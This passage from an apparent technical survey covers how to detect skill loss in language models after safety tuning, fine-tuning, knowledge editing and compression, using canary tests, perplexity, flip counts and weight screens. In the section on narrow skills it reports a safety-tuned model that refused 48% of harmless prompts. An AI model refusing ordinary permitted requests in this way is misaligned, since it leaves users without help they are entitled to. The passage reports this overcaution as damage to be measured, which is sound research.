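1. Sort the wrong answers into refusals, missing or unfinished answers, right answers in the wrong format, and finished answers that are wrong. Only the last group directly suggests a lost skill.
2. Ask again without changing the weights. Put a solved example in the prompt, or write the first line of working and let the model continue. If an answer comes back reliably, the model had not lost the ability.
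3. Fine-tune a copy of the model briefly on half of the test items and test it on the other half.
4. Give the original model, and if possible a model that never had the skill, the same brief training for comparison.

Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 sums right before safety tuning and 120 afterwards, so its canary score falls by 30 percentage points. Of the 80 failures after tuning, 40 are refusals, 12 have no final answer and 28 are wrong answers. When the tuned model is given the first line of working, it gets 172 right, so a loss of calculating ability accounts for at most four points of the drop.

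The third step comes from *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), which trained a model on one body of knowledge and then on another. The model's score on the first collapsed within 150 steps of starting the second. After one pass through half of the old material, the model answered nearly 100% of the other half correctly. At the end of the second training, the same procedure still recovered 96%. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that such a recovery usually takes 50 to 100 examples and one to three passes.

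Recovery is stronger evidence that a fact survived than that a skill did. Training a model on half of a list of capitals doesn't teach it the other half, so if it recovers those answers too, they must have survived in the weights. But training on a hundred multiplication problems can teach a method that works on the next hundred. The pruned models described earlier regained much of their arithmetic through training even though whole layers had been removed. The comparison models in the fourth step show how much of a recovery is new learning.

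### Smaller updates and graded rewards

Full fine-tuning changes a weight matrix in many directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, measured this with the stable rank of the change, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank was between about 40 and 100 in most layers. Earlier research suggested that refusal depends on only one or a few directions, so the rest of the change might be needless damage.

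LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, rules out most of those directions. It freezes the matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

The rank r limits how many independent directions can change, and α sets the scale. With r = 1 and a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

The researchers trained three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on DirectRefusal. They measured safety on two sets of harmful questions. They measured reasoning on AIME, GPQA and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, averaging eight attempts per problem. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and their reasoning scores stayed close to those of the original models. The largest drops were slight, in programming for the 14-billion-weight model and on AIME for the 8-billion-weight one. Using LoRA at rank 1 was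 enough to get these results, as was changing only 16 middle layers.

Their theory predicts when this should work. If the rank is higher than the new task requires, the damage to an old ability is roughly proportional to the excess rank divided by the number of dimensions that ability uses. Reasoning presumably uses many dimensions, so it should suffer little damage. LoRA was no longer effective when Xue and Mirzasoleiman tuned an ordinary chat model and tried to preserve its instruction following.

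LoRA does not reliably prevent forgetting either. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found severe forgetting after standard LoRA training. Mixing in text similar to the original training data and penalising KL divergence from the original model reduced the forgetting more than sevenfold, and the model learned the new task just as well.

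A preserved score can also mean that the training had no effect. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in 4 bits. Reasoning stayed intact, but safety remained at exactly 38.3%. With reworded examples and the same settings, safety rose to 98.7% and reasoning still didn't suffer.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of the supervised training with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes highly rated ones more likely. GPT-4o rates whether the reasoning considers safety, whether everything written is harmless, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer is useful. The paper calls these rewards verifiable, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reserves that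 term for rewards from a simple fixed rule, such as checking a number. By that definition, only the rewards for the mathematics and programming problems in the training mix clearly qualify.

The method also removes any part of the safety update that would directly harm reasoning. Let gₛ be the update direction that safety training asks for and gᵣ the one that reasoning training asks for. If they point in opposing directions, so that their product gₛ·gᵣ is negative, the method uses

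g̃ₛ = gₛ − (gₛ·gᵣ / ‖gᵣ‖²) · gᵣ

With gᵣ = (1, 0) and gₛ = (−2, 3), the result is (0, 3). The safety update keeps its second component and loses the first, which opposed gᵣ. As with AlphaEdit's protected facts, the protection covers only what is in the sample, and it is exact only for very small steps.

For DeepSeek models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights, the average score over two mathematics tests, two programming tests and MMLU changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points, respectively. The largest drop was on LiveCodeBench, where the 7-billion-weight model fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The percentages suggest that the test had 166 problems, which would make the drop ten problems. Without the projection, the same model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and about one point lower on LiveCodeBench, so the projection explains only a small part of the result.

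### Losses and gains after ordinary fine-tuning

Like quantization, ordinary fine-tuning can leave the average score almost unchanged while many answers change. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 256 medical exam questions. On four unrelated tests, 3.56% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, a net gain of 0.05 points.

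They also varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The table shows how many points accuracy changed after Qwen3-1.7B was fine-tuned on 1,024 examples to classify the stance of Chinese texts. The last column gives the share of originally right answers that stayed right.

| Learning rate | New task | Average of four old tests | Worst old test | Stayed right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
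| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | +12.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 97% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | +10.5 | −2.0 | −9.6 | 90% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | +9.7 | −3.0 | −19.6 | 82% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | −2.1 | −28.0 | −63.2 | 33% |

The test with the largest drop was probably SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. Two of the other tests have only two answer options, so a model could hardly lose 63 points on them, and the third has four. If so, the SVAMP score fell by almost 20 points at the third learning rate while the other three scores rose by an average of 2.5, as one would expect if SVAMP measured a canary skill. But SVAMP was the only one of the four that required a written answer, with a limit of 64 tokens, so a change in how the model wrote its answers could have caused the drop.

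Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted losses and gains for nearly 30 combinations of model and training. On a multiple-choice test, some losses are only lucky guesses that failed to repeat. With k options and accuracies a before and b after training, they estimate that share as

(1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

and subtract it. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, this removes two points from the losses. The table gives corrected figures for Llama-3.1-8B after two kinds of training, as percentages of all questions.

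| Questions | Instruction tuning: lost | Gained | Reasoning training: lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.3 | 35.0 |
| Logic | 10.9 | 17.0 | 4.8 | 28.9 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 | 29.0 | 2.8 |
| All groups | 10.8 | 11.4 | 9.3 | 15.4 |

After instruction tuning, losses and gains nearly cancelled out overall. A canary made of mathematics problems would have shown a clear improvement even though the model lost a quarter of its answers about culture. The culture group contains only two tests, on sports and film recommendations. The untuned model also had worked examples in its prompt, while the tuned models did not, so the losses may overstate what the model forgot.

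Some losses were clearly formatting failures. Models trained heavily on code gave a number when the test required an option's letter, or put the answer inside a Python program. OpenMath2, a Llama model trained on mathematics, lost 17.1% of the mathematics questions and gained only 6.9%, probably for a similar reason.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Harmon and colleagues saw similar patterns after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so they didn't report the two separately. But the public models they compared had been trained on different data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model both ways on the same prompts, in mathematics, chemistry and tool use. They made dozens of versions. Among those that had learned the new task equally well, reinforcement learning left scores on six older benchmarks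 almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

The researchers attribute the difference to the source of the training text. Reinforcement learning only makes the model's own successful answers more likely, whereas supervised examples can train the model to produce text it would never have written. The KL divergence between the original and tuned models on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

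A small experiment with images supports this explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network to label handwritten digits as odd or even, accepting any even digit as a correct answer for an even one. When they chose the supervised labels to stay as close as possible to the network's original outputs, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The training method therefore mattered less than how far it moved the model, which also fits Xie and colleagues' success with reworded refusals.

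Other studies mostly agree. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found more forgetting after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning, and *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning had almost no effect on scores on an instruction-following test. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the original model's circuits but learned the new task more slowly. It also notes that KL divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting.

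### Where narrow skills fit in

The safety-tax studies described here used contest mathematics, science questions, programming and word problems. None of them tested plain sums, counting items in a row or keeping pairs distinct. Harmon and colleagues included a test of counting objects and three tests of tracking shuffled objects, which resemble the swap between Ana and Carla. But they reported the counting results only as part of the knowledge group and the tracking results only as part of logic. They planned to release the answers to every question, which would let anyone score these skills separately.

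After safety tuning, plain arithmetic problems would be more useful for diagnosing damage than for detecting it, since ordinary word problems already show a large drop in performance. If a model still answers 347 × 68 as well as before but fails contest problems, the damage is probably in its long reasoning. If it gets worse at both and isn't refusing to answer, its ability to calculate may have suffered.

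Arithmetic problems would not reveal that a model has become too cautious. One version of Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model kept its reasoning scores but refused 48% of harmless prompts on three tests of excessive refusal, compared with 5% for the original. A version also trained on harmless prompts refused 22%. To detect this damage, an engineer needs harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

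## Perplexity and other cheap alarms

Tests of arithmetic, retrieval or excessive refusal are worth running only if they reveal damage that perplexity and other cheap measures miss.

### Single edits that ruin a model

Yang and colleagues made the first strong case for perplexity as an alarm. They used ROME to apply each edit in CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, to a fresh copy of GPT-J, then measured the copy's perplexity. A few edits raised perplexity to extremely high levels. The 30 worst copies also scored much lower than before on all three benchmarks the researchers ran.

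They repeated the search with two other models and counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000. A single ROME edit collapsed GPT-J in 85 cases, GPT-2 XL in 77 and Llama-2-7B in 21. These cases are at most 0.4% of the edits tested on each model, so an average over all edits would hide the problem. In GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, these edits mostly concerned a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "France" or "Xbox". In the worst Llama-2-7B case, perplexity rose from 37 to 7,751 and accuracy on PIQA fell from 78% to 51%, where guessing scores 50%.

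Locality can miss severe damage, and it can also raise a false alarm. An edit that changed Vanderbilt University's location from Nashville to Toronto in GPT-2 XL scored zero on locality, but the model's perplexity and PIQA accuracy stayed almost the same.

The full search covered four editing methods, three models and two sets of edits. It took about 43 days on one GPU, or roughly ten seconds per edited model, including the edit itself.

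To check that perplexity tracks ability more generally, Yang and colleagues used several editing methods to produce 23 levels of perplexity in each of the three models. Twenty were spread as evenly as possible between the unedited model's perplexity and 1,000, and the other three were near 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000. Higher perplexity went with lower scores on every test, and all the rank correlations were statistically significant (p < 0.01). The correlations were weaker on two tests with written answers, Natural Questions and SQuAD 2.0, because scores there soon fell to the level of guessing and stayed there.

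### Why a high correlation says little about mild damage

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, with 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for none. For N models, with dᵢ as the difference between model i's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (N(N² − 1))

Suppose an engineer has ten nearly intact models, ten badly damaged ones and ten ruined ones. Perplexity puts every model in the right group but orders the models within each group at random. A group of n models in random order adds n(n² − 1)/6 on average to the sum of squared rank differences, so the three groups add 495. Spearman's rank correlation is then about 0.89, even though perplexity gives no information about which of the nearly intact models is best.

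Yang and colleagues' sample has a similarly wide range. Llama-2-7B starts at a perplexity of 37, and twenty evenly spaced levels from there to 1,000 are about 50 apart, which would put the second-lowest near 90, more than twice the original. Ordinary 4-bit quantization often raises perplexity by less than 10%. The researchers recommend perplexity for spotting drastic changes, not for precise comparisons.

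In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) report a case of mild damage in which perplexity gives the wrong order. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways and tested it on financial tasks. Some were classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and others were questions that often require calculations from reports and tables.

| Version | Perplexity | Points lost in classification | Points lost on numerical questions |
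|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.22 | – | – |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Plain rounding, 4-bit | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights removed | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda, half the weights removed | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

Perplexity ranks the versions in the same order as their classification losses. For numerical questions, the rank correlation is 0.83 over all six versions but −0.5 among the three 4-bit ones. Three versions are too few to show that the relation reverses, but an engineer choosing between GPTQ and AWQ by perplexity would have picked GPTQ, which did worse on all four sets of numerical questions. GPTQ may have had an advantage on perplexity because it adjusts the weights to fit a sample of text, and both that sample and the perplexity test came from WikiText, a collection of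 Wikipedia articles.

A canary that tested only arithmetic might not have settled the choice either. On two of the four question sets, GPTQ introduced 419 new errors, of which only 69 were arithmetic errors. Another 184 were reasoning errors, and 106 involved the wrong unit or scale.

### The right order but the wrong size

Perplexity does better at ranking versions of one model by how much they have forgotten. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, stored the activations of four models, with about 2 to 4 billion weights, in 4 or 6 bits under various settings. They asked the models factual questions without supplying any text to consult. In 33 of 34 pairs of settings for the same model, the model lost more answers under the setting with the higher perplexity.

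The researchers compared this with a retrieval canary, in which the model had to recall which random token went with which key. The canary ordered only 27 of the 34 pairs correctly. Perplexity also better predicted performance on long documents, even though retrieval might seem better suited to that. It got 21 of 23 pairs right, while the retrieval test got about 17. One version of Qwen3-4B lost 32% of its factual accuracy but only 4% of its retrieval score.

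Perplexity was a poor guide to the size of the loss, however. In the best-tuned versions, it rose by 6 to 16% while factual accuracy fell by 10 to 23%. Most of the lost facts were obscure. In three of the four models, quantization erased 43 to 51% of the answers that no other model knew, compared with 6 to 9% of those that all the others knew. Obscure facts seldom appear in ordinary text, so losing them barely affects perplexity.

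Sathyanarayanan and Xu showed how large the mismatch can be within a single model by replacing the quantization errors in Llama-3.2-3B with random noise of the same overall strength. Perplexity was almost the same, at 8.94 with the noise and 8.84 with the real errors. But of the 777 questions the original model had answered correctly, the noisy model got 506 wrong and the quantized model got 227 wrong. Although nobody would deploy the noisy model, differences in size or training can't explain the gap, because both versions came from the same original model.

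*Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* found that perplexity tracks accuracy on tasks that reward fluent text but not on reasoning tasks.

### Writing a word without knowing its meaning

If models lose obscure knowledge first, a test of rare words might make a good canary. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tried this in *Saying, Not Knowing* with 429 rare English words, such as "recondite" and "dirge". They tested 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion weights that anyone can download in quantized form. They compared smaller versions of each model, usually down to about 2.6 bits per weight, with the most precise version they could run.

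In one probe, the model had to write three sentences on a given topic and include the word. A program checked that the word appeared, but not that the model had used it correctly. In the other probe, the model had to define the word in one sentence, and the program accepted the definition if it contained one of about seven synonyms or key phrases.

At the lowest precision, three models stopped working, losing at least 97% of their scores on both probes. Among models below 2 billion weights, the seven that still worked at this precision lost 20 to 67% of their definition scores, usually much more than they lost on including the word. Most models with about 3 billion weights or more lost 14% or less of their definition scores, though Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion, lost 43%.

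After quantization, Granite-4.0-H-1B, a model with 1 billion weights, still included the requested word 89% of the time, down from 91%, but defined only 48% of the words correctly, down from 84%. The original model defined a dirge as a mournful song. The quantized version said that "dirge" was not a recognised English word, but when asked to use it, wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

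Defining a word is harder than repeating it, so a general decline could produce the same gap. The researchers also tested 100 common words. Granite's accuracy in defining words fell by 44% for rare words and 12% for common ones, and the smaller drop could be chance. Accuracy fell more for rare words than for common ones in all eight models below 2 billion weights, and the difference was statistically significant in six. Rarity mattered even among the rare words. Of those Granite had originally defined correctly, it lost 57% in the rarest third and 37% in the least rare third.

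Singh and colleagues also measured perplexity for nine of the low-precision versions. Two are versions of Llama-3.2-1B from different providers, Unsloth and Ollama.

| Model | Rise in perplexity | Definitions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-7B | 18.0% | −1.3% (a gain) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7% | 3.6% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 47.6% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Unsloth) | 93.7% | 43.6% |
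| LFM2.5-1.2B | 137.9% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 145.3% | 66.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Ollama) | 158.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 241,000% | 100% |

The rank correlation is 0.96, yet perplexity rises of 44.7% and 47.6% went with losses of 3.6% and 43.6%. No single threshold would work for all these models. An alarm set at 40% would go off for Qwen2.5-7B, whose small loss could be chance, but not for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which lost a fifth of its definitions. An engineer could set a separate threshold for each model, but only after running the definition test.

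### Word definitions as a rival canary

Defining a word tests stored knowledge, while arithmetic and binding test whether a model can combine pieces of information correctly, so the two kinds of canary could fail at different times. In Singh and colleagues' results, the standard 4-bit versions of all the models with at least 1 billion weights kept their ability to define words, and most of the significant losses at 3 bits were only 4 to 8%. They cite a test by Song and colleagues (2025) in which a model with 1.5 billion weights fell from 59.1% to 46.5% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, between roughly 5 and 3 bits. If the models are comparable, the damage appeared earlier in word problems than in definitions.

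Definitions are also harder to score than sums. The researchers' first program accepted only one synonym per word and marked most of the original models' definitions wrong. A longer list of synonyms raised those models' scores to between 62 and 94%. Two language models then graded all 98,409 definitions as a check. Their scores were 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the program's on average, but their estimates of the losses from quantization usually differed from the program's by only two or three points. A human reviewer agreed with each grading model on 62 of 65 definitions.

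The whole study took about 155 hours of computing for 257 tests of model versions, or 36 minutes each. Definitions made up a quarter of the outputs, so a definition test alone would probably take less than ten minutes.

But rare knowledge doesn't always fail first. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied eleven compression methods to three models with 8 to 9 billion weights. On one set of factual questions, accuracy fell by a larger proportion for well-known people and things than for obscure ones. Even with mild compression, 22 to 35% of the answers that had been right became wrong. In the other two studies, the models that clearly lost rare knowledge first had at most 4 billion weights, so size may explain the difference. A knowledge canary should include both common and rare items.

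### Damage that passes several checks

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, used LoRA to make 1,000 sequential edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The MMLU score stayed the same to four decimal places. Anand then gave the model passages that asserted an answer and measured the log odds of the model's own remembered answer against the one in the passage. The spread of these log odds shrank by 36% on facts that had not been edited, so the model distinguished less between passages to believe and passages to reject. The error rate in the quarter of decisions it was most confident in rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

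Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, looked for damage in compressed models that three checks all miss. The first check required perplexity to be at most 1.15 times the original model's, and the second required accuracy on 513 MMLU questions to stay within a confidence interval. The third, fidelity, compared the internal activity of the original and compressed models on random inputs.

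They used low-rank compression, which splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices and drops the smallest ones. As a control, they pruned other copies of the model until perplexity rose by a similar amount.

Each prompt contained two made-up operating procedures, each with ten steps and an eleventh that applied only under a certain condition. The model had to list the exact steps of one procedure, once with the system in maintenance mode and once without. A program counted every listed step that came from the collection of procedures but didn't belong to the requested one. For Mistral and Llama, 24 procedures, three random seeds and the two mode settings gave 144 answers per version, while the Qwen test was smaller.

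| Model | Compression | Perplexity relative to original | Extra wrong steps per answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Low-rank, mild | 1.07 | 1.73 (1.08 to 2.42) |
| | Low-rank, stronger | 1.20 | 2.93 (2.15 to 3.75) |
| | Pruning | 1.18 | −0.15 (−0.38 to 0.04) |
| Qwen3-8B | Low-rank | 1.17 | 0.21 (0.04 to 0.38) |
| | Pruning | 1.17 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low-rank, mild | 1.09 | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.17) |
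| | Low-rank, stronger | 1.29 | 1.29 (0.74 to 1.88) |
| | Pruning | 1.29 | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.13) |

In all three models, low-rank compression caused many more wrong steps than pruning with a similar effect on perplexity. The evidence that such models pass the usual checks is narrower, because only Mistral clearly failed while its perplexity was within the limit. Kennedy and Kennedy count the Qwen version as passing, but its ratio of 1.17 exceeds their own limit of 1.15. The MMLU check was also weak, because its 513 questions give a confidence interval of about four points either way.

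The researchers call the extra steps invented, but the count includes steps copied from the other procedure in the prompt. Some of the failures may therefore be binding errors, in which the model attached a real step to the wrong procedure. The count would also exclude any steps the model made up in entirely new words.

### A screen based on the weights

Kennedy and Kennedy attribute the failures to errors that are both coherent and large. Low-rank compression removes whole directions from a matrix, so the errors in different weights form a pattern, whereas pruning errors are more scattered and partly cancel. With ΔW as the change to a matrix W and σᵢ as the singular values of ΔW, largest first, the researchers calculate two quantities over all the matrices:

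coherent fraction = Σ (σ₁² + … + σ₈²) / Σ ‖ΔW‖²

error rate = Σ ‖ΔW‖² / Σ ‖W‖²

The coherent fraction is the share of the error's energy in its eight strongest directions. The error rate is the error's energy relative to that of the original weights. The screen flags a model if the coherent fraction exceeds 0.007 and the error rate exceeds 0.01. It needs both sets of weights but no test questions.

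The screen classified all six Mistral and Llama versions correctly, including the mild low-rank version of Llama, which had a coherent but small error. The researchers had fitted the two thresholds to those same six versions, though, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the screen works. They also applied the screen to 18 other settings without running the procedure test on them.

The explanation is uncertain. The coherent fraction, which is the share of the error's energy in its eight strongest directions, was 0.8 to 0.9% for low-rank compression and 0.5 to 0.6% for pruning, so nearly all of the error lay outside those directions in both cases. Quantization, whose errors should also be scattered, passed the procedure test at a moderate strength but failed at a higher one, where it added 0.10 wrong steps per answer (0.03 to 0.20).

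Another weight-based predictor multiplies the compression ratio by the stable rank, a measure of how many directions a matrix uses substantially. In *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026), this predictor's estimates for attention layers correlated at 0.89 with the actual degradation on cases left out of the fit.

### What each alarm costs and misses

It makes sense to compute perplexity first because it exposes a ruined model within seconds. If perplexity has risen only slightly, the engineer still needs to test specific abilities, chosen based on how the weights changed and how the model will be used.

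| Alarm | Cost | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | About ten seconds per edited model, edit included | Collapse, and often which version of a model is worse | Which ability has declined, and by how much |
| KL divergence and total variation | One pass over the same text with each model | How far next-token probabilities have moved | Whether the changes make answers wrong |
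| Flips | The same questions for both models | Losses that equal gains hide in an average | Abilities that the questions don't test |
| MMLU accuracy | Hundreds to thousands of questions | Large losses of general knowledge | Errors in calculation, retrieval or weighing evidence |
| Kennedy and Kennedy's weight screen | Both sets of weights, no test questions | Low-rank compression likely to cause wrong steps | Unknown beyond the six versions used to fit it |
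| Definitions of rare words | Probably under ten minutes, plus a list of synonyms | Lost knowledge in small, heavily quantized models | Damage to calculation that leaves knowledge intact |
| Listing a procedure's steps | 144 answers per version | Steps from the wrong procedure | Damage from pruning |
| Fifty short sums | About a minute | Missing layers and large losses in calculation | Lost facts, long-text failures and small losses |
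| Retrieval from long texts | 12.8 million tokens for 100 texts of 128,000 tokens | Damage that appears only in long texts | Lost facts |

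## Whether a canary's failure predicts wider regressions

Published experiments test parts of the claim that a canary's score can predict losses on other tasks, but none tests all of it.

### What a canary has to forecast

In a fair test, the engineer writes down the forecast before running the other tasks. The test should also meet four conditions:

- The models are new. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) shows why this matters. It compares methods that estimate a benchmark score from a tenth of the questions. When researchers fitted these methods to weaker models and tried them on the strongest 30%, all but one did worse than the plain average of a random sample of questions.
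- The kind of weight change is new. A canary chosen on quantized models should also work on edited or safety-tuned ones.
- The damage is mild. A ruined model fails every test, so any test predicts any other.
- The forecast accounts for overall severity, as measured by KL divergence, for example.

A partial correlation handles severity. Let c be the canary's loss, y the loss on other tasks and s the severity. The correlation between c and y that remains after removing the influence of s is

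r(c, y | s) = (r_cy − r_cs · r_ys) / √((1 − r_cs²)(1 − r_ys²))

Suppose losses on the canary correlate at 0.81 with losses on other skills, and both correlate at 0.9 with KL divergence. The numerator of the partial correlation controlling for KL divergence is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, so the canary adds nothing to a linear prediction based on KL divergence.

For a simple alarm, the errors matter more than the correlation. Suppose 20 of 100 altered models have hidden damage, and the canary gives these results:

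| | Damaged | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| No alarm | 4 | 72 | 76 |

The canary flags 24 models, of which 16 (67%) are damaged. Among the 76 it passes, 4 (5%) are damaged, compared with 20% of all 100 models. These percentages depend on how common damage is. If only 5% of models were damaged, the same canary would catch 40 of the 50 damaged models in every 1,000 but also flag 95 of the 950 sound ones, so only 30% of flagged models would be damaged.

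A canary also has to fail early enough to warn of wider damage. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested probes that use a model's internal activity to predict when its output will get stuck in a loop. On a Mistral model, the probes detected 99% of the failures, but their early-warning rate was below one half, and the median first alarm came after the loop had begun. A canary that fails between the 50th and 100th edit, when the model's other skills also fail, has the same weakness.

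### Regular patterns of forgetting

Forecasts are possible only if losses on different tasks go together in some regular way. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, found such regularity after fine-tuning. They trained separate copies of OLMo, an open model with 1 or 7 billion weights, on 85 different tasks. They then measured how much worse each copy predicted about 140,000 documents like those in the original training data. The results form a matrix Z with one row per task and one column per document, which they approximated as

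Z ≈ α₁β₁ᵀ + α₂β₂ᵀ + … + αᵣβᵣᵀ

Each α contains one number per task and each β one per document. With r = 1, all tasks cause the same pattern of forgetting, only at different strengths. One pattern explained more than half of the variation, and three explained at least 69%.

If a few patterns dominate, a few examples can reveal which ones are present. After training on a new task, Jin and Ren measured forgetting on 30 random examples and predicted it for the rest. For an instruction-tuned model, they also predicted which right answers it would lose, and scored the predictions with

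F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The canary in the example above would score 73%. Jin and Ren's best methods scored 58% on familiar types of task and 44% on new ones, compared with 6% for random guessing.

These results give only limited support to narrow canary skills. The 30 examples were a random sample rather than a test of one skill. A simpler method, which gives each task a fixed severity and each example a fixed fragility, scored 56% and 44%, so severity and fragility account for most of what was predictable. The patterns were also less regular in newer models. Three patterns explained more than 88% of the variation in Pythia, but only about 65% in OLMo 2. An engineer also could not choose a canary by its resemblance to the training task, because no measure of similarity correlated with forgetting above 0.1.

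Later work supports the idea that a few patterns dominate. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) found that one to six patterns carried 50 to 90% of the forgetting it measured. Its theory is exact when training changes only a final linear layer, and an approximation otherwise. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, after training on chemistry texts, a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model forgot unfamiliar examples about four times as much as familiar ones, even though it had predicted both equally well just before that training. Unfamiliar items may therefore make more sensitive canaries.

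It is harder to forecast whether a particular fact will survive. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tracked 64 facts at a time through LoRA fine-tuning in models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. For each fact, they measured the margin between the log probability of the right answer and that of the most likely of three wrong answers. They measured how small changes to the weights affected these margins, then used the results to predict the effects of other small changes. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.974 to 0.998. But all five forecasts of forgetting that they preregistered using this method failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest one they had used to check the predictions.

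They had more success with an upper limit on the risk. Let a be roughly the lowest margin a fact reaches in a trial run, and let R measure how much the margin's sensitivity to the weights changes during that run. V is an estimate of the variance and c the largest possible effect of one step. If R is smaller than a, the chance of forgetting is at most

exp( −(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)) )

With a = 2, V = 0.25 and c = 0.1, the limit is 2% for R = 0.5 and 17% for R = 1. The proof covers a linear approximation of training, but the limit also held for the real models in all 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed. Leaving out R extended the guarantee to many more facts, but the guarantee then failed in 14 combinations, always on facts where R was at least as large as a. Su and Zhang also tried to decide from one summary number whether a whole run could do without R. This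 worked on the runs they had already seen but failed on runs from new starting points.

### Forecasting the damage from compression

Compression's effects should be easier to forecast, because an engineer knows its strength in advance. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured losses in mathematics (MATH-500), programming (MBPP) and multi-hop questions (2WikiMultihopQA). For each skill, they measured how far the log probability of 64 reference answers fell, in nats per token, rather than counting right answers.

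When they pruned the smallest weights of Pythia models, the losses in mathematics and programming followed curves of the form

loss = A · ((1 − d) / 0.3)^γ

Here d is the share of weights kept, and A is the model's loss when 30% of its weights are removed. The exponent γ was 3.75 for mathematics, so removing 30% of the weights does 4.6 times as much damage as removing 20%. For programming, γ was 3.05. Predicting A with a regression on the model's size, amount of training data and original loss reduced the average forecasting error from 0.41 to 0.25 nats in mathematics and from 0.52 to 0.29 in programming. For multi-hop questions, the regression raised the error from 0.50 to 0.81, because those losses followed no common curve and were negative at some pruning levels.

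The order in which skills degraded also varied between model series. The table shows the change in loss after removing 30% of the weights.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +0.49 | +0.56 | −0.26 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.79 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +4.04 | +4.69 | +3.59 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.68 | +0.77 | +2.89 |
| OLMo-3-32B | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.02 |

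A mathematics canary would have given a false warning about multi-hop questions in Qwen3-0.6B. In Gemma-4-31B, it would have understated the loss on those questions by a factor of four. A negative figure means only that the reference answers became more probable. In four pruned versions of OLMo-3-32B with negative figures, the share of correct answers did not rise.

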